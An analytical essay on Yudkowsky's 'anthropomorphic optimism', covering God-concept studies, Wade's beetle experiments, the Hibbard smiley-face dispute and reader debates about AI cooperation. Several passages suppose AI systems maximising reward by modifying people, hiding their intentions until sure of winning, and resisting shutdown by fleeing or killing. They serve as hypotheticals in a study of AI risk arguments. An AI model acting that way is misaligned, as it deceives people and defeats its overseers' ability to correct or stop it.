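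Researchers also dispute where the human limitations came from. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argues that the stories suggested them. In the river story, God frees the boy "before long", *though* he was busy with a prayer elsewhere. "Though" makes sense there only if being busy in one place could delay you in another, so any good reader would conclude that God does one thing at a time. Stories in which God enjoys a smell or watches some cattle also hint at a being with a nose and a point of view.

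Barrett and Keil had anticipated a similar objection. In one version, students first answered questions about what God can do, and their accuracy rose from 38.8% to 47.3%. They argued that this couldn't have happened if the mistakes came only from the stories. Westh replies that the stories needn't be the only cause. Their wording could push readers strongly toward a humanlike God while the readers' own ideas pushed back a little. He thinks readers didn't humanize Mog, Beebo and Swek in the same way because they had a written description in front of them that countered the wording. He proposes repeating the experiment with the suggestive wording removed.

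His criticism also applies to Uncomp, since the experimenters changed only a few words of the stories. It is less damaging to the broader worry about AI, because people mostly hear about AI in ordinary language, which is full of the same suggestions. But we can't tell from the numbers how much of the humanlike picture people already had.

The larger gap between the experiment and Yudkowsky's use of it is that the experiment didn't test beliefs about motives. The items covered place, movement, attention and the senses, but not what God or Uncomp wanted. Barrett and Keil had also told the students that Uncomp was built to do good and had a program for ethics, so a student who expected it to be kind was only following the description. The study supports the claim that people can slip into picturing a computer as humanlike while knowing that it isn't. It doesn't test whether they attribute their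 own desires to it, which is what the magazine cover was about.

A later study of God concepts, *Attributes of God* (2016), is a little more relevant. Researchers asked people directly whether God could have various human properties, and people accepted psychological properties more often than bodily ones. This suggests that people attribute a human-like mind to God more easily than a human-like body, though agreeing that God has a mind is very different from deciding what God wants.

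### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Researchers can now study how people think about artificial minds without inventing a computer like Uncomp. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 67% of people attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The paper separates two things people may have in mind when they do this: felt experience and intelligence (abilities such as reasoning and planning). Someone can credit a chatbot with a lot of intelligence and very little felt experience.

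According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), attributing consciousness to today's chatbots goes beyond both the evidence and expert consensus. The paper doesn't conclude that everyone who does so is being irrational, and it leaves open which attributions are reasonable and which are delusions.

Whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people hopeful or afraid matters for Yudkowsky's diagnosis, since by 2006 he was worried mainly about misplaced trust. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports a survey of users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an AI companion app. The group that saw more of a mind in its chatbot (an average rating of 5.74 against 3.81) also reported more affective trust, the kind that comes from feeling close to someone (5.74 against 4.03), and less fear of the chatbot (1.02 against 1.90). The two groups had almost the same cognitive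 trust, or confidence in the chatbot's competence (4.56 and 4.49).

In this survey, a stronger impression of a mind went with warmth, not with alarm or greater faith in the chatbot's abilities, which is the direction that worried Yudkowsky. But seeing a mind may not have made anyone more trusting. The two groups had chosen different products, and people who already like confiding in a chatbot may be more inclined to see a mind in it. People who are frightened of chatbots are also unlikely to use one regularly.

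Fred's mistake also differs from seeing too much of a mind in something, because he never considered the alien's mind at all. A Replika user who thinks hard about what the app might be feeling could be wrong that it feels anything, but has at least considered the mind that would be doing the admiring. To catch people making Fred's mistake about an AI, researchers would need to ask them what they would like it to do and, separately, what they expect it to do, and then check whether their wishes were shaping their expectations.

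## How does a preference turn into a prediction?

Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (4 August 2008) tries to explain how people's wishes influence their forecasts without their noticing. Anthropomorphic optimism is his term for predicting that a nonhuman process will choose the outcome you would rank highest. The essay begins with people who use their own brains to predict something that works so differently from a brain that they have no licence to do so. A licence is a reason to think that two systems share enough causal structure for one to predict the other. You have one when you predict what your neighbour will do, because your neighbour's brain works much like yours.

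His main example was a group of biologists who expected predators to have fewer young when food was short. He mentioned AI only briefly, though he told readers that the essay had "a fairly heavy subtext" about it.

### The options nobody thinks of

If your tribe were about to run short of food, you might suggest that every couple have one child and then use birth control until the shortage was over. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't even occur to you to suggest that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's children, especially the girls.

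He explains this by describing the brain as a search process. A tribe could respond to a food shortage in countless ways, including hopping everywhere on one leg and chewing off its own toes. A brain that considered them all would never finish, so it goes straight to options that rank high in its preference ordering, its ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and never comes up with most of the others. This works well when you are making plans for yourself, because you would have rejected the missing options anyway.

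It works badly when you use the same search to make a forecast:

1. You ask how some other process will deal with a problem.
2. Your brain searches for good solutions, and finds ones that are good by your standards.
3. The best of them strikes you as the obvious answer, so you predict it.
4. The other process ranks the options differently, or has no ranking in the human sense, and produces something you never considered.

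Yudkowsky writes that an option's rank is "not an inherent property of the option", because it depends on the optimization process doing the ranking. The essay describes an error with the same structure as the mind projection fallacy, though it never names the fallacy. Fred, the illustrator, treated attractiveness as a fact about the woman and used his own score to predict what the alien would do. The forecaster likewise treats being a good solution as a fact about the plan and uses that to predict what evolution or an AI will do.

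According to the search account, a forecaster faces a difficulty that Fred didn't. Fred could see both the woman and the alien, and only had to ask whose taste mattered, but a forecaster may never think of the right answer. Remembering that evolution selects by different standards from yours won't solve this if you apply those standards only to the plans you have already thought of, because the right answer may not be among them.

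A reader called tlhonmey doubted that the list is so short, and cited *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's satire in which the Irish poor sell their babies as food. On this view, people often think of dreadful options and reject them without mentioning them. Yudkowsky gives no experiment that would settle the matter. The forecast is the same either way, but it is easier to correct if you thought of the dreadful options and rejected them, because you can bring them back without having to search for them.

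The same reader pointed out that evolution adapts existing traits much more often than it produces new ones, which is why a giraffe has the same number of neck bones as nearly every other mammal. The order in which natural selection reaches solutions therefore depends partly on what the animal already has and does. Yudkowsky had said that there is no obvious search order, since a mutation for restraint and a mutation for cannibalism seem about equally simple, but a species that already eats some of its young may not need much of a change to eat more.

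### Changing the argument and keeping the conclusion

Some people make the mistake openly. A biologist might say that evolution will make predators limit their breeding because that is how the biologist would design them. Yudkowsky writes that he occasionally came across this open version in discussions of AI. It seems easy to correct by pointing out that evolution doesn't work the way a biologist does.

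In his experience, people always keep the conclusion and find a new reason why evolution, which follows quite different criteria, would do exactly what they would have done. The illustrator did this when he suggested that the alien would re-engineer itself to like soft skin.

Yudkowsky pictures an argument written on a page, with its conclusion on the bottom line. The person rubs out everything above that line and writes a better-looking argument in the space. The obviously faulty step has gone, but the forecast is the same as before, and so is the preference that originally produced it. He sums this up as "optimism in, optimism out". (The new argument might still be sound, and how much a diagnosis of this kind can tell you about that is a separate question.)

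Yudkowsky thought people do this because of tribal politics. If you want your rival Uglak dead, you will get further by arguing that the tribe's interests require it than by admitting that yours do. Yudkowsky says we are descended from people who made such arguments well, not from those like Uglak who failed to convince the tribe that its moral code required sparing them. He adds that people argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe, so we evolved an instinct to believe that other people's goals, properly understood, require them to do things our way. His 2001 example of the would-be chief who sincerely overrates himself relied on the same idea.

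Two readers questioned the claim that honest believers usually have an advantage in persuasion. One, posting as Hopefully Anonymous, wasn't sure it was true. The other, Michael Vassar, asked for evidence and said that research on deception had fairly soundly refuted it. According to Vassar, most people detect lies about as often as they would by guessing. If so, lying makes people only slightly less persuasive, and there would have been less evolutionary pressure for us to be sincere. Yudkowsky replied to Vassar about something else but didn't answer this objection.

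Vassar's evidence may not settle the question, because guessing whether a stranger in a laboratory is lying is not much like judging somebody you have lived beside for twenty years. Still, the essay offers no evidence to counter it. This does limited damage to the essay's argument, because the claim about honesty is meant to explain where the habit came from. People could keep a favourite conclusion and replace the argument for it even if the habit began some other way.

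Wherever the instinct came from, it is useless against natural selection. Arguments can change what a tribe does because its members listen to them. Natural selection involves no one to persuade, so even an excellent argument that foxes would be fitter with fewer cubs has no effect on how many cubs they have. An AI may be able to follow the argument, but like Bloogah, it could understand your preference without sharing it.

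The essay alarmed a reader named Lara Foster, who asked how humans could overcome this if everyone is tainted. Yudkowsky replied, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." He recommended looking for mathematics that gives precise predictions, as engineers do, because wanting a different answer doesn't change the result of a calculation. The mathematics for the biologists' foxes is fairly simple.

### Why restraint loses

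The biologists included Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, who were writing before 1966. According to *The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023), Wynne-Edwards, the best known of them, believed that animals had commonly evolved to sacrifice some of their own reproduction so that the local group would not outgrow its food supply.

The explanation was group selection, in which some groups survive and spread at the expense of others. Suppose foxes live in several separate groups. Where they breed freely, they eat all the rabbits and starve. Where they hold back, the rabbits last, and the foxes can send colonists into the empty territories. Over time, most foxes should come from groups that held back. The biologist Barry Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, lists what this requires: foxes must inherit the tendency to hold back, groups must differ in how fast they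 grow or die out, and the benefit to the group must outweigh the cost to the individual. (Yudkowsky used foxes and rabbits as stand-ins, having forgotten which species the dispute was about.)

George C. Williams and other critics replied that a cheater can always invade a restrained group. You can see why in a simple haploid model, where each animal carries one copy of each gene and its young are always the same type as their parent. If a population starts with 99 restrained foxes and one greedy one, and a greedy fox leaves twice as many surviving offspring as a restrained one, the ratio of greedy to restrained foxes doubles every generation. After *n* generations it is 2ⁿ to 99.

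| Generation | Greedy foxes as a share of the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 13.9% |
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 8 | 72.1% |
| 10 | 91.2% |

A famine doesn't reverse this. If it kills nine in ten foxes of each type, the ratio of greedy to restrained foxes stays the same, and the greedy type keeps spreading among the survivors. The greedy foxes' cubs can also eat the rabbits that the restrained foxes left.

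Restraint can therefore win only if whole groups die out and restrained groups replace them faster than greed spreads inside each group. Sinervo points out that groups usually take far longer to go extinct than individuals take to reproduce. A restrained group also has to keep greedy foxes out, because a single arrival is enough to restart the spread shown in the table.

Yudkowsky gave the general condition in a 2007 essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, reprinted by Read the Sequences. Restraint can spread if

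C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal that practises it and B is what its neighbours gain. F_ST measures how closely related an average animal is to the neighbours who benefit. If a fox gives up one cub and four more of its neighbours' cubs survive as a result, C/B is 1/4, so the neighbours have to be more closely related to it than half-siblings are. Relatedness matters because the benefit has to go mainly to animals that carry the same gene for restraint.

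He also described a simulation in which restraint lowers an animal's fitness by only 3%, and a group made up entirely of restrained animals does twice as well as an entirely selfish one. With 25 animals in each group, and newcomers from other groups replacing a fifth of those that die, the two types coexist. If the group size doubles to 50, or the fitness loss doubles to 6%, the selfish type takes over completely. Once the loss is above 10%, restraint survives only in groups of around five animals. The restrained foxes in the table have a much larger loss, because they leave half as many offspring as the greedy ones.

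None of this rules out small families. A bird may do better with four big eggs than with eight small ones if more of the chicks survive. But that bird is maximising its own surviving offspring, not saving food for its neighbours.

A reader, Marcio Baraco, complained that Yudkowsky was predicting the failure of the biologists' theories after the fact. Baraco had a point, because someone in 1960 could have overestimated the strength of group selection through bad mathematics, without any sentimental feelings about foxes. Yudkowsky had anticipated the complaint, imagining a reader who asked why he was being so uncharitable. He answered by citing an experiment in which group selection was as strong as anyone could want. If restraint didn't evolve even then, he argued, the biologists had both misjudged the strength of group selection and failed to ask what else it might produce.

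### What the beetles did

In the 1970s Michael J. Wade kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* in his laboratory. Every 37 days he counted the adults, then bred the next round from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. He also kept control populations without choosing among them.

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection among individuals was therefore reducing population size on its own, and Wade's large populations stayed large despite it.

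Yudkowsky wrote that the beetle populations became small because the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", not because the beetles restrained their breeding and lived in peace with enough food for all. He thought this was obvious in hindsight. If you select for groups with few adults, "of course" you will get animals that eat other animals' children.

The edited version of *Anthropomorphic Optimism* on Read the Sequences cites Wade's 1976 paper for this claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he looked up the paper and couldn't find the result. In Wade's table of averages, adults in the small populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults in the large populations. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae in particular.

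Goldsby and colleagues report the opposite, that cannibalism was higher where Wade selected for smallness. Their own experiment used self-replicating computer programs, and they mention the beetles only as background.

The text of Wade's paper explains most of the confusion. On average, the small populations equalled or beat the controls on every measured trait that should affect population size, yet they contained far fewer adults, which Wade called unexpected. When he looked at the small populations one at a time, he concluded that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some took longer to develop, and some produced fewer eggs. The small populations differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits he measured. The averages had hidden these differences because a population that did badly on one trait could do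 well on the others.

Cannibalism increased in some of the small populations, but it was one of several changes and wasn't the typical one. The paper doesn't support the claim about female larvae. Wade measured the sex ratio, and it shows no sign that any population was singling out females. Carlsmith wondered whether Yudkowsky had a different paper in mind. ProQuest lists follow-ups that Wade published in the journal *Evolution* in 1977 and 1979, but the essay's note cites only the 1976 paper.

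Yudkowsky was wrong to present cannibalism as the outcome that replaced reduced breeding, because both occurred. The beetles' lower fecundity was the experiment's closest result to what the biologists had predicted, yet he told his readers that nothing of the kind had happened. The beetles may not have been limiting their breeding for the good of the group, since poor health could also reduce the number of eggs.

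A weaker version of his argument still holds. The biologists predicted one way of keeping numbers down, the one a considerate human would have chosen. Selection produced several, including one they would probably have hated. That is what you would expect if they had skipped the options they disliked. But Yudkowsky's "of course" has a similar fault, because he treated the most shocking of several outcomes as the only one anybody should have expected.

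Cannibalism was at least a reasonable prediction. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, studied a closely related flour beetle in which cannibalism greatly affects population size. Inbred strains with high and low rates of cannibalism had stayed distinct for more than twenty years without selection to keep them apart. Selection for small populations could increase a habit that is inherited, varies between strains and reduces numbers.

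Wade's selection rule also allowed for cannibalism, because he counted only adults, whether the females had laid fewer eggs or the adults had eaten the larvae. A reader, bigjeff5, remarked that selecting for fewer young would have forced some kind of restricted breeding. That would have been a poor test, because the biologists' prediction could hardly have failed. Another reader asked what would have happened if Wade had also selected against cannibalism, but nobody in the thread could answer. Wild foxes would face a different test, since in the theory selection favours groups that survive a shortage, and a small group isn't necessarily good at that.

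### Did the group selectionists lose?

A reader called Wiseman objected that the experiment proved the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. Wiseman argued that Wade had selected for small groups and got them, so group selection works, and it doesn't matter whether the beetles kept their groups small by eating their young. bigjeff5 replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that group selection works, and was criticising the belief that it would favour individuals who sacrificed their own reproduction.

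The 2007 essay calls group selection "possible but very difficult" and says that the idea later revived in a drastically different form. Laboratory results support group selection more strongly than "very difficult" suggests. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, part of a series defending the idea, describes a review in which Wade's student Charles Goodnight concluded that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment tried. *Experimental studies of group selection* (Stevens 2000) covers natural and manipulated populations of plants, insects and birds. Group selection occurred in all the studies and was often as strong as selection among individuals.

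Experimenters, however, can create conditions that foxes may never meet. Sinervo says that group selection is helped by small groups, rapid turnover of groups and very strong selection among them. Every 37 days, Wade chose which populations would found the next round. The evidence since the 1970s therefore makes group selection look more plausible than Yudkowsky's readers might conclude, but it doesn't show that Wynne-Edwards was right about restraint in the wild.

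Yudkowsky says the biologists began with a beautiful picture of nature in harmony and then searched for a mechanism that would produce it, but he doesn't quote any of them on what they found beautiful or how they came to the theory. He infers their motives from the match between their mistake and what a kind person would want. That match is suggestive, but somebody who overlooked the cheater problem could have arrived at the same theory.

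### Was the essay too hopeful about people?

A reader called J Thomas made the sharpest comment, saying that humans facing a shortage did find the other approach. Traditionally, Thomas wrote, they have enslaved their neighbours and made them produce food for the masters' children. They might castrate the men. If a slave became pregnant, they counted her child as surplus, and they customarily left surplus children out to die. Thomas treated China's rule of one child for urban couples and two for farming couples as an exception, and suggested that China had to try to be fair because it officially had no outsiders to enslave.

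Thomas then asked why Yudkowsky hadn't thought of any of this. He guessed that Yudkowsky, being a good man, had assumed other people would also look for a solution that was fair to everyone. "He applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings," Thomas concluded.

This history is from memory, with no sources, and "traditionally" covers many societies with different practices. But Thomas needs only some societies to have done these things, and some certainly have practised slavery and infanticide.

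Yudkowsky answered that he had said eating the girls wouldn't occur to *you*, his reader, not that no human would think of it. He added that the biologists hadn't thought of it either, and that anthropomorphism is usually "1st-World-o-morphism".

The reply protects his account of how the biologists went wrong, since they could have projected the values of a comfortable modern society as easily as those of the whole species. But it gives up the essay's claim that the preference ordering that guides the search is "innate". If a plan is unthinkable to a modern biologist and was ordinary policy for a slave-owner, then upbringing must determine a good deal of what comes to mind. The reply also weakens the case for predicting other people's behaviour from your own. Their brains may be built like yours, but that doesn't tell you what somebody from a very different society will do in a famine.

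Some modern academics did arrive at the ugly option. Tooby recalls that the anthropologist Marvin Harris explained warfare and male supremacy as population control that had spread by group selection among human cultures. Killing infant girls was part of Harris's account. Tooby thinks the theory was terrible, but Harris can't have reached it by picking the solution he would have liked best. He was trying to explain practices that anthropologists had already described, so he didn't have to think of them himself.

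## Whom was the diagnosis aimed at, and did they reason that way?

Yudkowsky seldom named the people he was diagnosing. The editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks* asked him to quote specific opponents, but he usually felt he couldn't. In an email of 6 June 2006, he explained that most of them had made their arguments aloud or on mailing lists, and that nobody expects an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standard of a published paper.

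The exception was Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had proposed training AI to value human happiness. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had picked him because the proposal appeared in "a peer-reviewed AI journal", but it actually appeared in a column in *Computer Graphics*.

Two other hopes, found mainly in comment threads, are that a very intelligent AI will discover the right morality and that it will see cooperation as rational. You can check any of these hopes for projection by removing the assumption that the AI would think like the person who holds the hope. Any argument that remains needs a separate answer.

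### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's idea of controlling robots with laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them.

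Hibbard did not assume that a machine would be humanlike by default. He wrote that intelligent machines "will not have human natures but rather the natures we give them". He thought it very dangerous to give them any interests of their own. He also warned against having them maximise average happiness, because that might reward them for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the hard-wired code might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because the AI would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

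Yudkowsky answered in an email of 12 June that Hibbard had confused two tasks. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. Sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile" is harder, because the pictures don't come with labels. He called Hibbard's mistake the mind projection fallacy, since Hibbard was treating the classification as a property of the picture.

He illustrated the problem with a story that may not be true and that he has never traced to its source. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Researchers who wanted a weather detector could have used the same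 photographs and ended up with a tank detector.

*Magical Categories*, a post from August 2008, puts numbers on this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Each image can go in either of two groups, so the number of possible rules for sorting them is 2 raised to the power of that number. A few labelled smiles, frowns, cats and boats rule out only some of these rules. Some of the remaining rules count a molecular smiley face as a smile, and Yudkowsky points out that the AI never saw one in training.

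In the post, Yudkowsky also accuses Hibbard of two anthropomorphic errors. One is underestimating how complicated his own idea of a smile is, because his values adjust its borders without his noticing. The other is anthropomorphic optimism, in that Hibbard couldn't believe a superintelligence would count molecular faces as smiles because doing so would rank very low among his own plans. Yudkowsky admitted in the email of 6 June that he had himself spent some years judging a system's stupidity by how far it strayed from what he wanted.

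### Did Hibbard project?

Hibbard's main argument in 2006 didn't depend on putting himself in the machine's place. In his first email of the exchange, he pointed out that he had already revised the proposal in 2004. In the new version, one set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, and be rewarded when people agreed with the results. A second set would learn how to behave, and be rewarded for the human happiness that the first set recognised.

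In his email of 15 June he argued that people agree closely enough on classifications to understand one another. They certainly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore learn to classify as people do, as long as it was rewarded for agreeing with them.

This is a claim about what a particular reward would teach, so calling it anthropomorphic doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. It couldn't build them during training, so nobody would have had the chance to mark them as wrong. Hibbard didn't address this example, and replied only that he had never said neural networks were the right algorithm for intelligence. The dispute then depends on how the AI learns what counts as agreement, which neither could settle without a worked-out design.

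Some readers of *Magical Categories* agreed with Hibbard about intelligence. One, bouilhet, argued that an AI stupid enough to confuse smiley faces with happy people would fail in many other ways long before it could make that mistake on a galactic scale. Rob Bensinger replied that the dangerous AI might be an earlier one, clever enough to program more intelligent successors but not to understand human values.

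The best evidence that Hibbard projected is an email he sent in May 2003. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI trained on signs of happiness could meet its goal by drugging people, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that babies first love their mothers for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that these values grow much richer as the babies learn. "This elaboration of simple values will happen in any truly intelligent AI," he wrote. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

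Here Hibbard did predict a machine's behaviour from his own marriage. His belief that human brains are also reinforcement learners might have justified this. But a husband is moved by much more than a reward for hearing a happy voice, and for an AI with only that reward, the tape recording might be enough. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (July 2008), Yudkowsky calls this kind of prediction "empathic inference" and argues that it fails for a mind whose emotions we have never felt.

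Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he says that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smiley faces, but called that argument "moot".

In the smiley-face example, the AI has the wrong idea of happiness, whereas in the failure that Hibbard admitted, it recognises satisfaction correctly and changes people to get more of it. This second failure is close to the objection about drugs that he had dismissed in 2003. *Magical Categories* also includes a version of it, in which an AI that has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a human smile wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

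Yudkowsky was right that the proposal was dangerous and that Hibbard had at times used his own mind as a guide. But Hibbard described his error as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, citing technical work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and didn't say that he had been projecting.

### Would a clever AI discover the right morality?

In a comment on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Roko suggested that if there are objective values "implicit in the structure of our universe", a significant fraction of possible minds will come close to them. He didn't expect those values to be especially human, and thought they would probably leave out our obsessions with sex, romance and raising children. He also asked for advice on how to avoid rationalising whatever he already valued.

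Yudkowsky replied that "convergent instrumental values are neither universalizable nor objective". These values are aims, such as survival, that help with almost any goal. If one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and another wanted as many cheesecakes, both would want to survive and to control all the resources in the universe. Each would therefore prefer the other dead, and humans would prefer that neither had ever existed.

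Roko accepted all this and asked why it mattered. He said the aims he had in mind were self-preservation, acquisition, efficiency and creativity, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described as basic drives of AI. Roko thought they captured the best aspects of human civilization, though not of individual behaviour, and he could think of no better short description of transhumanism's goals.

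His original suggestion was conditional on objective values existing, and he expected them to differ from ours, so it wasn't a projection. Another reader, Larry D'Anna, answered it more directly than Yudkowsky did. D'Anna couldn't imagine what it would mean for the universe to contain a value. He added that if you discovered one that required you to torture kittens, you would surely ignore it. An AI could likewise ignore one that required it to be kind.

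I think Roko's second comment is more open to the diagnosis.

Roko admired these drives in a civilization of people, where creativity produces things that people enjoy. A paperclip maximiser's creativity would go into making paperclips. Yudkowsky's example shows this difference without any theory about why Roko liked the drives, although Michael Vassar told Yudkowsky that he had misunderstood Roko.

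A later version of the hope appears in the comments on a March 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. A reader called mjgeddes suggested that general intelligence may be impossible without consciousness. On this view, an AI trying to understand other minds would have to model them, and some of its models might become conscious, reflect on morality and in effect take over the whole system.

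The first half of this is a claim about how minds work, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. But mjgeddes gives no reason why a conscious model that reflected on morality would reach conclusions that are good for us. People who reflect on morality often do care about it more afterwards, but they start with human feelings, and mjgeddes may have assumed, without noticing, that the model would have them too.

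### Would it see that cooperation is rational?

Caplan's readers also argued that AI would cooperate. James of Seattle expected AIs to live in a society of AIs, with something like an Interpol to find and stop dangerous ones. He thought a very clever paperclip maximiser would then cooperate to avoid being switched off, and would also want to help colonise the universe because that would produce the most paperclips.

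This argument doesn't assume that the AI is kind or humanlike. A paperclip maximiser would cooperate because doing so would get it more paperclips. But AIs might keep the peace among themselves and still do nothing for us. Another reader, Mark Bahner, asked where the human Interpol was that protects squirrels, cockroaches and bacteria.

A reader called Brian replied that humans, unlike squirrels, can communicate with other rational beings, and that perfectly rational AIs would "act exactly like we do when we behave rationally under the same external conditions". Of all the optimists quoted here, Brian comes closest to stating the fallacy outright. Bahner asked what the perfectly rational response would be if somebody tried to turn the AI off. It might run, kill the person or allow the shutdown. You can't tell which of these is rational without knowing what the AI wants, and Brian's prediction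 leaves that out.

Yudkowsky had discussed a similar hope in *Contaminated by Optimism*, posted two days after *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. There he also warns that you have already made most of the mistake once you let a hopeful idea come to mind and start asking whether it could be true. His example is the claim that an AI would keep humans around because diverse points of view help creativity. He asks why, even if that were so, it would keep you in a nice house with air conditioning rather than in a tiny cell with electric shocks on days when you had no interesting ideas. He adds that it might get more variety from 20 humans whose brain states it randomly disturbed.

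He also gives a rough calculation. If a nice outcome takes 10 bits of information to specify, an unrelated process has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of producing it. Genuinely good outcomes take far more. This is a sound reason not to expect a good outcome by coincidence, but it applies only if the process is unrelated to what we want. One commenter on *Contaminated by Optimism* made this point by asking for an argument that AI is especially unlike us.

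Two other comments there make a version of the cooperation argument that needs a proper answer. A reader, steven, wasn't certain that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to spare some resources for humans, in case it was living in a simulation whose makers might reward it. Somebody asked whether steven spent much time making paperclips for the same reason. The reply was that keeping everyone alive would use very little of the AI's resources, and that beings with humanlike goals seemed likely to run more simulations than paperclip maximisers would. This argument is very speculative, but it is about the AI's incentives.

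The other comment was about markets. Companies want profit, but many people believe that competition between them produces nice results anyway. Yudkowsky agreed that this has something to do with customers' wishes entering the system as demand, which is why the market builds houses with air conditioning and not tiny cells. This suggests that it is reasonable to hope for an AI's cooperation only when the AI needs something that people can refuse to give it. Swami, a reader of Caplan's, made the same point about human niceness, which he attributed to our dependence on one another. He wrote that "the niceness requirement is gone" if a very powerful AI doesn't depend on us.

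### Caplan agrees and isn't alarmed

Caplan had none of these hopes. Yudkowsky had listed four statements and asked Caplan which he denied. Caplan agreed with the first, at least in the sense that AIs are not "automatically nice". He also agreed that a paperclip maximiser could hurt you without hating you, because it could use your atoms, and that it would hide its intentions until it was nearly certain of winning.

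He disagreed with the third statement, that AI might gain abilities very rapidly or end up far ahead of us. He thought Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky on this, and said he would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before then. He therefore also rejected the fourth statement, that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He said no species is automatically nice, including ours. He expected some dangerous AIs, but only because governments would build them on purpose, and he found this no scarier than the governments we already have.

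The diagnosis of anthropomorphic optimism hardly applies here. Caplan wasn't predicting a kind AI, so his calm can't be explained as projecting his own kindness onto the machine. Convincing him that AI minds can be very different from ours wouldn't help either, because he had largely accepted that. One reader, John, raised a better objection. If a paperclip maximiser is as dangerous as Caplan had just agreed, somebody could build a harmful AI by accident, without any government wanting one.

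Caplan may have used a human as his model in one place. He wrote that a greater role for AIs made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played a historic role in nuclear politics. He seems to have imagined a human leader without the temper. Yudkowsky's *Points of Departure* (September 2008) criticises Hollywood for similarly portraying "emotionless" AIs that mostly act like people repressing their emotions. An AI without passion might still have a terrible goal, and might pursue it more steadily than an angry president would.

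But this was an aside, and Caplan's case didn't rely on it. He needed AIs to remain roughly as manageable as governments, which depends on how fast they improve and how far ahead of us they get. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, because his reply in the comments was mostly about timing. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still going on two years after an AI passed an hour-long test of every human ability that conversation can reveal.

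## Does exposing a projection show that an AI will be unfriendly?

Showing that someone's hope about AI came from their own wishes does not show that the hope is false. Concluding that it does would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a belief because of what caused it when there is other evidence to consider. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, so the dream no longer counts for or against it.

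Yudkowsky used Kekulé's dream as an example in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), which he posted less than a month before *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He thought the origin of a belief sometimes matters. You can't check the chess computer Deep Blue's whole search yourself, so if it recommends a move, you trust the move because you know how the program searches. But he warned readers to consider any technical arguments first, and not to expect good information about a technical question from "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved". He added that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that a claim is no more likely to be right because a bad source says the opposite.

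Yudkowsky sounded less careful that August, in the same reply to Lara Foster that mentioned bridges. He told her that the vaguely optimistic arguments of "various meddling dabblers" about their own AI designs "can be tossed out the window". This is consistent with the earlier post only if an argument is vague and contains nothing except its author's expectations. Hibbard's argument had technical content, since he claimed that a particular reward would teach an AI to classify things as people do. Rejecting a bad argument for friendliness also doesn't give you a reason to think that an AI will be unfriendly.

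Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why by separating unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which are usually wrong. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable but still right about half the time. To show from a belief's origin that it is probably false, you would have to trace it to an anti-reliable source. Klement thinks this is rarely possible, and he sees little reason to count wishful thinking as anti-reliable.

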